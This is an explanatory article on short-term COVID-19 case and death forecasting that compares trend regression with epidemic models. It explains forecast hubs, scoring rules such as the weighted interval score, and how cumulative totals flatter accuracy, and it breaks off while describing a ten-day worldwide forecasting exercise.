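# Short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths by simple regression and by epidemic models

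## What was being forecast, and by what kinds of model?

Short-term forecasting of COVID-19 means predicting how many cases and deaths health authorities will report over the next few weeks. From March 2020, dozens of university groups, government agencies, companies and private individuals published such forecasts, mostly for one to four weeks ahead, a distance called the forecast horizon. Officials hoped to use them to allocate resources, and researchers hoped to plan vaccine trials with them.

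Some forecasters extended the recent trend in cases and deaths. Others modelled how the virus passes from person to person and ran the model forward. The second approach takes far more work, and it is not obvious that it improves short-term forecasts enough to justify that work.

### Reported counts and infections

Forecasters tried to predict the official counts of positive tests and deaths. Nobody could observe how many people caught the virus in a given week, and the case counts left out people who never took a test or who tested at home and didn't report the result.

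The gap between confirmed cases and actual infections was wide. Researchers can estimate it from blood surveys, which show what share of a population has already had the virus. *Data-driven mechanistic framework with stratified immunity and effective transmissibility* divides the cases confirmed between two surveys by the number of infections that the surveys imply for the same period. For example, if the share with a past infection rises from 4% to 6% in a population of one million, there were 20,000 new infections. If the authorities confirmed 5,000 cases in that time, they found a quarter of those infections.

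*Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020* estimates that 22.4% of infections in the United States were detected up to 1 January 2021, but only 13.2% in the median state from March to May 2020. Countries differed even more. Estimates in *Estimation of the fraction of COVID-19 infected people* for the period up to September 2020 range from 5% in Italy to 99% in Qatar, with half of the 50 countries studied below 20%. All these figures are model estimates, and the US ones depend on the assumed infection fatality rate, so the second digit is not very reliable.

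The share of infections that the authorities detect changes over time, which makes cases harder to forecast. If the share were constant, a doubling of infections would still show up as a doubling of cases. In early September 2020 Poland required four simultaneous symptoms for a test, and in late October it cut the requirement to one, according to *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021). Such a change can raise the case count even if the epidemic itself stays the same. Poland probably missed some deaths too, since reported COVID-19 deaths did not match the rise in deaths from all causes.

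Forecasters predicted the reported case count, despite its flaws, because anyone could check a forecast against it soon after the week ended. No such record exists for infections. The reported count also affected policy, since German legislators used the number of cases reported over seven days as their main criterion for tightening or loosening restrictions.

The counts are late as well as incomplete. Symptoms usually begin some days after infection. In Belgium, people with symptoms then took 2.3 days on average to get tested and had their positive result 2.9 days after symptoms began, as *Key performance indicators of COVID-19 contact tracing in Belgium* records. One in ten waited more than six days for the result. Hospital admissions and deaths come later still. Ward and Johnsen (2021), in *Understanding an evolving pandemic*, estimated that the average time from infection to hospital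 admission in Britain was between 8.0 and 9.7 days, depending on the phase of the pandemic, and from infection to death between 17.4 and 24.7 days. Deaths then take time to enter the statistics. In England in April 2020, this took up to four days for around 80% of deaths, a figure that *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* uses to correct for late reports.

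Today's case count mostly reflects infections from a week or more ago, and today's death count reflects infections from about three weeks ago. *Time warping between main epidemic time series in epidemiological surveillance* estimates that the lag between reported cases and reported deaths in the United Kingdom changed during 2020 and reached about 18 days at its longest. This lag gives forecasters of deaths much more advance notice than forecasters of cases, because many of the people who will die in the next two weeks have already tested positive.

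### Running totals and weekly counts

The cumulative count is the total number of cases or deaths reported since the epidemic began. The incident count is the number newly reported in one day or week, which is the difference between two successive cumulative counts. The figures below are invented and describe a region that starts with a total of 10,000 deaths.

| Week | Cumulative deaths on Saturday | Incident deaths in the week |
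|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,400 | 400 |
| 2 | 10,900 | 500 |
| 3 | 11,500 | 600 |
| 4 | 12,040 | 540 |

In week 4 the weekly count falls by a tenth after rising for two weeks, which may be the first sign that the wave has peaked. The running total still rises, because it can fall only if someone corrects the records.

The weeks in such data run from Sunday to Saturday. For a forecast submitted on Monday 12 October 2020, the "one week ahead" target in the American collection of forecasts was the running total on Saturday 17 October minus the running total on Saturday 10 October. The forecast period therefore ended only five days after submission. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives this definition and lists running totals as a target for deaths but not for cases. The parallel project for Germany and Poland collected forecasts of both weekly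 counts and running totals for cases and deaths.

### Two kinds of model

A simple regression forecast extends a line, a growth rate or a curve fitted to recent counts. By the end of week 3 in the table, a forecaster has seen weekly counts of 400, 500 and 600 deaths. A straight line adds another 100 and gives 700 for week 4, while a constant growth rate repeats the latest rise of 20% and gives 720. The actual count was 540, so both forecasts were too high, and repeating the 600 would have been closer. Repeating the latest count is called the naive baseline, and evaluators compare other forecasts against it. Simple regression is fast and needs no knowledge of the virus. It is one of many statistical models that learn patterns from past data, the more complex of which include neural networks. Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues (2020), in *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, say the main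 weakness of these models is that they leave out the causes of spread, so they forecast poorly when people change their behaviour.

A mechanistic model represents how infection passes between people. The most common kind is the compartmental model, which sorts the population into groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and uses equations to move people from one group to the next. A renewal equation is more compact and calculates today's new infections from those of recent days and the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Agent-based models simulate individuals. One Polish team built its simulated population from census data and included contact tracing, testing and quarantine. Forecasters fit any of these models to the counts so far and then run it forward. If the model tracks true infections, they must also convert these into reported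 cases and deaths, accounting for missed infections and delays. An advantage of mechanistic models is that they can include reasons for a trend to change, such as a fall in the number of people who can still be infected.

Both kinds of model were common. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* covered 105 models of the Belgian epidemic, of which a little under half were mechanistic.

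Many of the models that produced real forecasts combine regression with an epidemic model. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a small epidemic model for cases but set its growth rate by regression, with an adjustment for the day of the week. It then forecast deaths as a fraction of the forecast cases, and estimated that fraction by regression too. A team at the University of Southern California turned its epidemic model into a set of simple linear regressions. EpiNow2, from a group at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, uses a mechanistic model to estimate past infections and a changing reproduction number, and accounts for reporting delays. It then holds the reproduction number constant from the day of the forecast onward, which is close to assuming that the current trend continues.

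This makes any sorting of models somewhat arbitrary. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, an analysis of 47 European models, uses a "semi-mechanistic" class for models in the middle and an "other" class for the rest. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used the same classes in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, and assigned models to them based on the teams' short descriptions. Some forecasts fit neither kind, such as an entry in the German and Polish project that averaged guesses that experts and lay people entered in a web app.

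### Ranges and scenarios

A point forecast is a single number, such as 700 deaths next week. A planner cannot tell from it whether 900 deaths is very unlikely or quite likely. A forecast with a prediction interval adds a range and a probability, for example a 95% chance that the count will be between 500 and 950. Forecasters usually submitted these ranges as quantiles. A quantile is a value that the count should stay at or below with a stated probability, so the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% interval. The American project accepted up to 23 quantiles for deaths but only seven for cases, because it also took case forecasts for more than 3,000 counties and had to limit the volume of data.

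Because the forecasts included ranges, it also made sense to collect totals and weekly counts separately. Four weekly point forecasts can be added up to get the four-week total, but the total's range can't be calculated from the weekly ranges alone, because its width also depends on whether a miss in one week tends to carry over into the next.

A forecast states what will actually happen, including the effects of any closures, so later data can prove it wrong. A scenario estimates what would happen under a given assumption, such as how many people would be in hospital in May if schools closed on Monday. If the schools stay open, nobody can find out whether that estimate was right. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published sets of assumptions for planners in *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* and warned that these "are not predictions of the expected effects of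 COVID-19". Mistaking one for the other caused a lot of public confusion.

In practice, the distinction between forecasts and scenarios is not always clear. Most models in the German and Polish project assumed that current measures would stay in place, which is itself a scenario, and did not try to anticipate new restrictions. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* compares 28 American models, of which only seven explicitly assumed that distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Leaving out such changes matters little over one or two weeks, because new measures take time to affect the counts, but it can matter a great deal over four weeks, especially for cases. Bracher and colleagues therefore concentrated their evaluation on the first two weeks.

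### The forecast hubs

In early 2020, each group posted forecasts on its own website, in its own format and for its own targets, so comparing them fairly was nearly impossible. A forecast hub solves this by collecting forecasts in one format before the outcome is known. It can then score them all against the same data and combine them into an ensemble forecast, often by taking the median.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC set up with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, began collecting forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations in April 2020 and added weekly cases in July. During the first month, its staff copied forecasts from the teams' websites more or less by hand. From May, the teams had to submit their own. Anyone who used the correct file format could take part. Cramer and colleagues' list of contributors includes people at Google, Microsoft, Walmart,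 Los Alamos National Laboratory and a high school in Maryland. By May 2022, the hub held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models. Each file carries a time stamp, so no team could improve a forecast without detection after seeing the result.

The German and Polish COVID-19 Forecast Hub registered its evaluation plan on 8 October 2020 and issued the first forecasts under it four days later, as the second wave was starting. Thirteen teams took part. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub followed in March 2021, with funding from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, by Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, reports that this hub gathered forecasts from 48 models in its first year, covering reported weekly cases and deaths in 32 countries. Most of the reliable evidence on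 the accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts comes from these three archives.

### Does it help to know how the virus spreads?

An epidemic wave slows because people become immune, stay at home or obey a new rule. Mechanistic models include these processes, so they might predict the turn, whereas a line fitted to past data would continue the trend. The argument for mechanistic models should be stronger for a new disease, because statistical methods rely on past data and there was hardly any in 2020.

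Over a few weeks, however, immunity often changes little, and many of the deaths that will occur result from infections that have already happened. Bracher and colleagues add that some teams had built their models to study restrictions over many months. A model tuned to fit the whole epidemic may follow the latest few data points less closely than a plain extrapolation does. Bracher and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons for influenza and dengue in which statistical models forecast slightly better, though seasonal diseases have long records and far fewer sudden changes in testing and policy.

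Much of the disagreement is about the reproduction number in the weeks after the forecast. A mechanistic model can calculate the effects of a change in transmission very well, but modelers have to supply that change as an input. If they assume the reproduction number will stay at its latest value, they are doing much the same thing as extrapolating the recent trend.

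## How is a forecast scored, and why does a running total flatter it?

Evaluators compare a simple regression with an epidemic model by measuring how far each one's forecasts missed. They can measure this in several ways, and the same models can rank differently under each. The choice between scoring the weekly count and the running total matters even more, because a poor forecast of the week can look almost perfect as a forecast of the total.

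### Errors of a single number

The absolute error is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. In the invented region above, a straight line gave 700 deaths for week 4 and the count was 540, so the absolute error was 160 deaths. For $N$ forecasts $\hat y_i$ with outcomes $y_i$, the mean absolute error is

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|y_i-\hat y_i|$$

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the outcome before averaging:

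$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{y_i}$$

The straight line's percentage error was 160/540, or about 30%. Percentages are easy to understand and make small and large places comparable, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) advise caution with them in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. Forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die is a 50% error, and so is forecasting 2 when 4 die, although the first error matters far more.

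MAPE also encourages low forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 100 deaths and 300 deaths are equally likely. A forecast of 200 will be off by either 100% or 33%, which averages to 67%. A forecast of 100 will be off by either 0% or 67%, which averages to 33%. The forecaster gets the best expected MAPE here by naming the lowest plausible number, which is not the forecast a hospital needs. Percentage error is also undefined when nobody dies.

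### Scoring a range

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside a model's prediction intervals. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper ends of the interval for outcome $y_i$,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1(l_i\le y_i\le u_i)$$

where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A good set of 95% intervals has a coverage close to 0.95. Coverage alone is easy to game, though. A forecaster could give an absurdly wide interval 19 times out of 20 and an absurdly narrow one the other time, and reach 95% without knowing anything about the epidemic.

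The interval score therefore counts width as well. For an interval with a nominal coverage of $1-\alpha$ (so $\alpha=0.05$ for a 95% interval), it is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1(y<l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1(y>u)$$

The first term is the interval's width. The other two penalize an outcome below or above the interval, and they grow with the size of the miss. Lower scores are better.

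The factor $2/\alpha$ gives forecasters a reason to report the interval they believe. For a 95% interval, the factor is 40. Raising the upper end by one death always adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts 40 if the outcome lies above the interval. These effects cancel on average when the chance of such an outcome is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is the chance that a 95% interval should leave above its upper end. A forecaster who reports anything else must expect a worse score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

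The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the median $m$ with $K$ intervals:

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\frac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose a forecast for week 4 has a median of 700 deaths, a 50% interval from 640 to 770 and a 95% interval from 500 to 950. The outcome is 540 deaths.

- The median is off by 160, and half of that is 80.
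- The 50% interval is 130 wide and the outcome lies 100 below it. With $\alpha=0.5$, the interval score is 130 + 4 × 100 = 530. Its weight is 0.25, which gives 132.5.
- The 95% interval is 450 wide and contains the outcome, so its score is 450. Its weight is 0.025, which gives 11.25.

These add up to 223.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 89.5, in units of deaths. Of this, 17.5 comes from the width of the intervals and 72 from forecasting too high. Evaluators often report these parts separately because they show whether a model's intervals are too wide or its forecasts tend to miss in one direction. A worked example in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* mislabels the penalty for an outcome below the interval as "underprediction", although such a forecast is too high.

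The table compares this forecast with a much more confident one, whose 50% interval is 690 to 710 and whose 95% interval is 670 to 730, and with a single-number forecast of 700.

| Forecast | WIS if 540 die | WIS if 700 die |
|---|---|---|
| Median 700, wide intervals | 89.5 | 17.5 |
| Median 700, narrow intervals | 146.6 | 2.6 |
| 700 with no range | 160 | 0 |

Narrow intervals improve the weighted interval score (WIS) when they contain the observed value and worsen it considerably when they miss. For a forecast of a single number, the WIS equals the absolute error, so evaluators can compare point forecasts and ranges on one scale.

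For deaths, the US hub used the median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026), which tests forecasts that use wastewater data, calls the WIS the "de facto standard" in epidemic forecasting. Earlier US influenza forecasting contests used the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The hub could not easily use this score because quantiles don't show how much probability a forecaster gave to outcomes far outside the widest interval.

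The logarithmic score and the WIS can also disagree about which forecast was better. In an example by Bracher and colleagues, one forecast has a mean of 60 deaths and a wide spread, another has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread, and 190 people die. The first has the better logarithmic score because its long tail gave 190 deaths a slightly higher probability. The second has the better WIS, 88.9 against 105.3 (figures from Bracher, Ray and colleagues' *Correction*, 2022), because it was closer to 190. If the forecasts had been for hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, which is still far too few but better. The logarithmic score makes more sense where one badly misguided forecast does great damage.

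### The naive baseline

A WIS of 89.5 deaths would be very bad for Vermont but excellent for the whole United States, so evaluators compare each model with the naive baseline, which the US hub created in May 2020.

The baseline's median is the latest week's count at every horizon. The hub team's software note *quantile baseline* gives the code for calculating its range from past counts. The program collects all past weekly changes and includes the negative of each, so that a rise of 100 also enters as a fall of 100. It then draws a change at random for each week ahead and adds the draws to the latest count. After 100,000 simulations, it replaces negative counts with zero and calculates the quantiles.

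After week 3 in the invented region, the past changes are +100 and +100, and the program adds their opposites, −100 and −100. The simulated counts lie between 500 and 700 one week ahead, and between 400 and 800 two weeks ahead. The median stays at 600, even though deaths have risen every week. Comparing a model with this baseline is therefore a fair test of whether the model captures anything about the trend. The baseline is easy to beat just after a state has reported a backlog of old deaths, because it repeats the inflated count.

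### Models that skipped weeks or places

Few teams forecast every state in every week. The WIS is usually low when few people are dying, so a team that joined in a quiet summer would have a better average than one that also forecast the winter surge. The US evaluation required a model to have valid forecasts in at least 60% of the 79 weeks, each covering at least 25 of 51 locations (the 50 states and the country as a whole), but this still left large gaps.

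Relative WIS deals with the gaps by comparing models two at a time, using only the forecasts that both made. For models $a$ and $b$, the ratio is

$$\theta_{ab}=\frac{\text{mean WIS of } a \text{ on shared forecasts}}{\text{mean WIS of } b \text{ on shared forecasts}}$$

To calculate a model's relative WIS, the evaluators take the geometric mean of its WIS ratios against the other models and divide it by the same mean for the baseline. The baseline therefore has a relative WIS of 1.

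A hypothetical example has one quiet week and one surge. The baseline has a WIS of 10 in the quiet week and 100 in the surge. Model A has 8 and 80. Model B has 9 in the quiet week and skips the surge. The plain averages are 55 for the baseline, 44 for A and 9 for B. B's average is the lowest because it leaves out the surge, but A did better in the quiet week, which both forecast. The relative WIS is 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, which means that their errors were 20% and 10% lower than the baseline's.

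The adjustment relies on the assumption that doing well against the other models is about equally hard in every week and place. A team could still gain by sitting out the weeks in which its own model was unusually bad. A score of 1 means matching the baseline, and the baseline differs between studies. *EpiFlow* uses a standard statistical time-series model, while *The influence of ensemble size and composition* uses a replica of the European hub's ensemble, which is much harder to beat than a repeat of last week's count.

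Large counts also dominate averages, and relative WIS does not correct this. The US evaluators therefore left the national forecasts out of their overall averages. They also left out the territories, where a model could improve its average by correctly forecasting almost no deaths.

### Why a log scale changes the rankings

Bracher and colleagues think large counts should dominate the score, since that is where most people are dying. But Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out that because an epidemic grows by multiplication, absolute errors treat equal mistakes about growth unequally. Suppose weekly cases stay at 1,000, after one forecaster predicted they would double and another predicted they would halve. The absolute errors are 1,000 and 500, so the forecaster who predicted doubling appears twice as wrong.

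If evaluators take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome first, both errors are log 2, or about 0.69. The general result is simple. If cases start at $y_0$ and grow at an average rate $r$ for a time $t$, they reach $y_0e^{rt}$. For a forecast that assumes a rate $\hat r$ instead,

$$|\log \hat y-\log y|=t\,|\hat r-r|$$

The error on the log scale is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. When small, it is also close to the percentage error. To score ranges on this scale, evaluators take the logarithm of every quantile and then calculate the WIS. The order matters because the logarithm of a finished WIS is not a proper score and can reward overconfidence.

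Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models from the European hub on the log scale, using forecasts from March 2021 to December 2022 in 32 countries. For any single outcome, the models mostly ranked in the same order as on the ordinary scale. The order changed when scores were averaged over many weeks and countries, because the log scale weights the weeks differently. It penalizes missing the start of a wave far more heavily. On the ordinary scale, much of a model's score comes from overshooting at the peak of a wave, when counts are high. For two-week forecasts by the hub's ensemble, a tenfold higher median went with a WIS a little over seven times higher on that scale, so big waves in big countries largely determined the averages.

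The ensemble came first on both scales. One model that often overshot moved up on the log scale. The naive baseline moved down, because its intervals often reached almost to zero, and the distance from 1,000 to nearly zero is very large on a log scale. This is partly an artefact of adding 1 to every count, which the researchers did because zero has no logarithm. The amount added affects the results. When they added 0.001 instead, the smallest countries had the most weight. They had also removed about 13% of the observations as anomalies, along with a few absurd forecasts, so the test shows how the scale changes rankings in fairly clean data.

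Which scale is better depends on the decision. Someone ordering hospital beds needs to know how many beds the forecast was off by, while someone watching for a new wave when counts are low learns more from the log scale. Bosse and colleagues recommend using both. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* has since used log-scale scores in its evaluation for England, and *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* has done the same for Australia.

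### The arithmetic of running totals

Any of these scores can be misleading if the target is badly chosen. Suppose a country has had 1,000,000 cases so far. A forecaster predicts 70,000 more for next week, and 100,000 occur. The weekly forecast is 30% too low. But the forecaster can present it as a forecast of the running total, 1,070,000 against an actual 1,100,000, which is only 2.7% too low.

The absolute error is 30,000 in both cases. If $C$ is the total so far,

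$$(C+\hat y)-(C+y)=\hat y-y$$

The forecaster already knew $C$, so it adds nothing to the error, but it adds a million cases to the number that the error is divided by. Even a forecast of no new cases would miss the total by only 9.1%. The percentage error also tends to shrink as the total grows. If the country had already had 10 million cases, the poor forecast above would miss the total by 0.3%, so a forecaster's percentage error can fall month after month without any improvement in the forecasts.

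Scoring on a log scale has the same problem, since it also measures relative error. The ordinary WIS does not have this problem for forecasts one week ahead. Adding a known total of one million to the outcome and to every quantile shifts them all by the same amount and leaves the score unchanged, as long as nobody revises the old counts.

Over several weeks the absolute errors are no longer equal. The error in the total after $h$ weeks is the sum of the weekly errors $e_1,\dots,e_h$:

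$$E_h=e_1+e_2+\dots+e_h$$

In the next table, the forecaster predicts 70,000 cases in each of four weeks, while the real wave rises and then falls.

| Week | Observed cases | Weekly error | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | −30,000 (30%) | −30,000 (2.7%) |
| 2 | 110,000 | −40,000 (36%) | −70,000 (5.8%) |
| 3 | 90,000 | −20,000 (22%) | −90,000 (6.9%) |
| 4 | 50,000 | +20,000 (40%) | −70,000 (5.2%) |

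This forecast missed both the rise and the fall, and every weekly forecast was off by at least 22%, but the error in the running total stayed below 7%. In week 4 the forecast was far too high, which made the total more accurate by cancelling part of the earlier errors.

In absolute terms, though, the running total can make a forecaster look worse. Errors in the same direction add up, so the four-week forecasts tend to dominate any average, which can change the outcome of a comparison. In *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, Taylor and Taylor (2022) compared ways of combining the US hub's forecasts. The median of the models had a WIS 43% better than their mean for cumulative deaths, but only 7% better for weekly deaths. The median is much less sensitive than the mean to a few wild forecasts. The models and locations in the two sets also differed somewhat,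 so the running total may not explain the whole gap.

A planner may reasonably want a sum, such as all the deaths expected in the next four weeks. This sum starts from zero on the day of the forecast, so earlier deaths don't lower the percentage error.

### Fitting a model to a running total

Running totals also cause trouble when a forecaster fits a regression to them. Ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a line or curve, assumes that the random errors in the data points are independent. Errors in weekly counts may be close to independent, but errors in running totals can't be, because each total includes all the earlier weeks. If a laboratory finds 500 extra cases by chance in week 3, those 500 are also in every later total.

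If the weekly errors are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the errors in the totals for weeks $t$ and $t+1$ is $\sqrt{t/(t+1)}$. By week 20 it is 0.98. The regression treats the 20 totals as separate pieces of evidence, although each one mostly repeats the one before, so its intervals are too narrow.

R-squared, the usual measure of fit, can be high for running totals even when the fitted line describes the weekly counts badly. It is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line or curve accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. Suppose that weekly deaths alternate between 100 and 300 for eight weeks. A straight line fitted to the weekly counts has an R-squared of 0.05. The running totals are 100, 400, 500, 800 and so on up to 1,600, and a straight line fitted to these has an R-squared of 0.99, even though it implies about 205 deaths every week. The R-squared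 is so high because running totals almost always rise, and nearly any rising curve will account for most of their variation.

During the West African Ebola epidemic, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured how much fitting to running totals distorts a model's estimates. They simulated 39-week outbreaks, 500 at each of three levels of reporting noise, so they knew the true reproduction number. They then fitted a compartmental model to the weekly counts and, separately, to the running totals.

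On average, both fits came close to the true reproduction number. But the fits to running totals gave much narrower intervals, and those that should have contained the true value 99% of the time did so only about 25% of the time. Adding up the weeks also smooths away the noise in the reports, so these fits greatly underestimated it and the model seemed to agree very well with the data.

These intervals were for the reproduction number, not for future case counts. King and colleagues also forecast the real epidemic in Sierra Leone, where a model fitted to running totals gave a far narrower range than one fitted to weekly counts. But the second model also allowed for chance in how the disease spread, so that comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the totals. The simulation is stronger evidence because only the data differed. It also shows that the problem affects epidemic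 models too. King and colleagues advised fitting models to the raw counts and "never to temporally accumulated data".

### From cumulative to weekly deaths

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began with running totals. Cramer and colleagues date its first ensemble forecast of cumulative deaths to 13 April 2020, and it added weekly deaths in June. Its change log shows that the ensemble was still forecasting both in November 2021, but the hub's main evaluation scored only weekly deaths.

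The likely reason is that errors build up in a running total, as Bracher and colleagues had described in the paper that introduced the hub's scoring method. Nicholas Reich, whose laboratory ran the hub, was a co-author. With weekly deaths, a large miss in the first week does not automatically count again in the next three, and evaluators can see whether a model predicted a turn in the wave. One drawback is that a weekly count could fall below zero when a state removed deaths from its records. The evaluators left out the 11 cases in which this happened.

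## How does extending a recent trend produce a forecast?

Every simple regression forecast assumes that something will stay the same, such as the weekly count, the change from one week to the next, or the growth rate. More elaborate methods use past data to estimate how much of the latest change usually continues.

### Three ways to continue the same counts

Suppose a region has reported totals of 10,000, 11,000 and 12,200 cases on three successive Saturdays. The last two weekly counts are therefore 1,000 and 1,200. Let $y_T$ be the latest weekly count and $h$ the number of weeks ahead. The naive baseline repeats the latest count:

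$$\hat y_{T+h}=y_T$$

A straight line adds the latest change again every week:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=y_T+h\,(y_T-y_{T-1})$$

A constant growth rate multiplies by the latest ratio every week:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=y_T\left(\frac{y_T}{y_{T-1}}\right)^{h}$$

Here the change is 200 cases and the ratio is 1.2.

| Forecast | Repeat | Straight line | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in week 1 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,440 |
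| Cases in week 2 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,728 |
| Cases in week 3 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,074 |
| Cases in week 4 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,488 |
| Total after one week | 13,400 | 13,600 | 13,640 |
| Total after four weeks | 17,000 | 19,000 | 19,930 |

One week ahead, the linear and growth-rate forecasts differ by only 40 cases, far less than the usual noise in such counts. By week 4 they differ by almost 500, and after ten weeks the linear forecast would be 3,200 weekly cases and the growth-rate forecast about 7,400. Relative differences are much smaller in the running totals. In week 4, the growth-rate forecast is more than twice the repeated count, but its running total is only 17% higher.

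A growth rate is usually better early in a wave, because each infected person infects others. It also works better when cases are falling, because a steady percentage decline never produces negative counts, as a falling straight line eventually does. But none of the three methods can forecast a peak while counts are still rising, which is one reason some forecasters turned to S-shaped curves.

### Fitting more than two weeks

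Two points determine a line exactly, so they give no information about noise. Forecasters therefore usually fit a regression to more weeks. For a constant growth rate, they take logarithms of the counts and fit a straight line to those:

$$\log y_t=a+rt+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate and $\varepsilon_t$ is the random error in week $t$. The forecast is $\hat y_{T+h}=e^{a+r(T+h)}$.

Suppose the same region had weekly counts of 500, 700, 1,000 and 1,200 cases over the last four weeks. Fitting a line to the logarithms of these counts by least squares gives a slope of 0.298, or growth of 35% per week. The forecast is then about 1,700 cases next week and 4,150 four weeks ahead. Using only the last two weeks gave a growth rate of 20% and a forecast of 2,488 cases four weeks ahead. Changing the window changed the forecast much more than switching between a line and a growth rate did.

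The regression also gives a prediction interval. If $s$ is the typical size of the errors around the fitted line, $n$ the number of weeks and $\bar t$ their midpoint, the interval on the log scale is

$$\log\hat y_{T+h}\pm c\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(T+h-\bar t)^2}{\sum_t(t-\bar t)^2}}$$

where $c$ depends on the chosen probability and on $n$. The 1 under the root stands for the noise in the new week, and the other two terms for uncertainty about the line. The last term grows with the horizon, because a small error in the slope matters more further out. In the example, the 95% interval is about 1,110 to 2,600 cases for next week and 2,000 to 8,600 for week 4.

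Those intervals are wide because four points are too few to estimate the noise well. They still understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the growth rate was constant throughout the window and will remain so, which ignores the possibility of a lockdown or a new variant. Forecasters can instead build the range from the errors of their own past forecasts, which reflect some changes of this kind.

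A longer window averages out more noise but includes older growth. If the weekly errors are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on the log scale, the standard error of the growth rate is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

If the growth rate changes steadily, the fitted rate is the rate in the middle of the window, $(n-1)/2$ weeks before the latest count. In the next table, we assume 10% noise and a growth rate that falls by five percentage points every week.

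| Window | Typical error from noise | Error from old growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 14 points | 2.5 points |
| 4 weeks | 4.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 8 weeks | 1.5 points | 17.5 points |

Under these assumptions, a fitting window of three or four weeks works best. Small places need longer windows because their counts are noisier, while shorter windows work better when behaviour changes suddenly. On the log scale, an error in the growth rate causes four times as much forecast error four weeks ahead as one week ahead.

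### Exponential smoothing

A window gives full weight to every week inside it and none to the week before. Exponential smoothing reduces the weight of older data gradually. With a multiplicative trend, the forecaster keeps a running estimate of the level $\ell_t$ and of the growth factor $b_t$. When a new count arrives, the proportional surprise is

$$\varepsilon_t=\frac{y_t-\ell_{t-1}b_{t-1}}{\ell_{t-1}b_{t-1}}$$

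and the forecaster updates both estimates:

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}b_{t-1}(1+\alpha\varepsilon_t),\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}(1+\beta\varepsilon_t)$$

The forecast is $\hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t b_t^{\,h}$. A high $\beta$ makes the growth factor respond quickly to news, much like a short window.

The best-known use of this method in the pandemic applied it to running totals. In the region above, suppose the level was 11,000 and the growth factor was 1.10. The forecast total is then 12,100. The actual total was 12,200, which is 0.83% higher. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.4$, the new level is 12,180 and the new growth factor is 1.104. The next forecasts are about 13,440 after one week and 18,070 after four.

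These forecasts are lower than the straight line's because the total had grown by about 11% when the weekly count had grown by 20%. When a wave recedes, the bias is upward. Suppose the weekly count had dropped from 1,000 to 800 and the total had risen from 11,000 to 11,800. Repeating the total's growth of 7.3% gives 858 new cases for the next week, although the weekly count is falling. Repeating a growth factor above 1 for the total always implies that weekly counts will rise.

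Forecasters simulate the prediction intervals for this model because no formula gives them. They draw a random $\varepsilon$ for each future day, update the level and the growth factor, and repeat this thousands of times. The intervals widen fast because each draw also changes the growth factor for all later days.

### Ten days ahead for the whole world

Fotios Petropoulos and Spyros Makridakis, two forecasting researchers, began testing this model live at the end of January 2020, with only ten days of data. Every ten days they posted on Twitter a forecast of the worldwide total of confirmed cases. *COVID-19: Forecasting confirmed cases and deaths with a simple time-series model* (Petropoulos, Makridakis and Stylianou, 2020) evaluates twelve rounds of forecasts, from February to May. The researchers also forecast deaths, but they made these forecasts live only from mid-April and calculated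 the first seven rounds afterwards. They forecast only ten days ahead because, as they explained in *IJF special section* (2020), the ranges for longer horizons would have been too wide to be useful.

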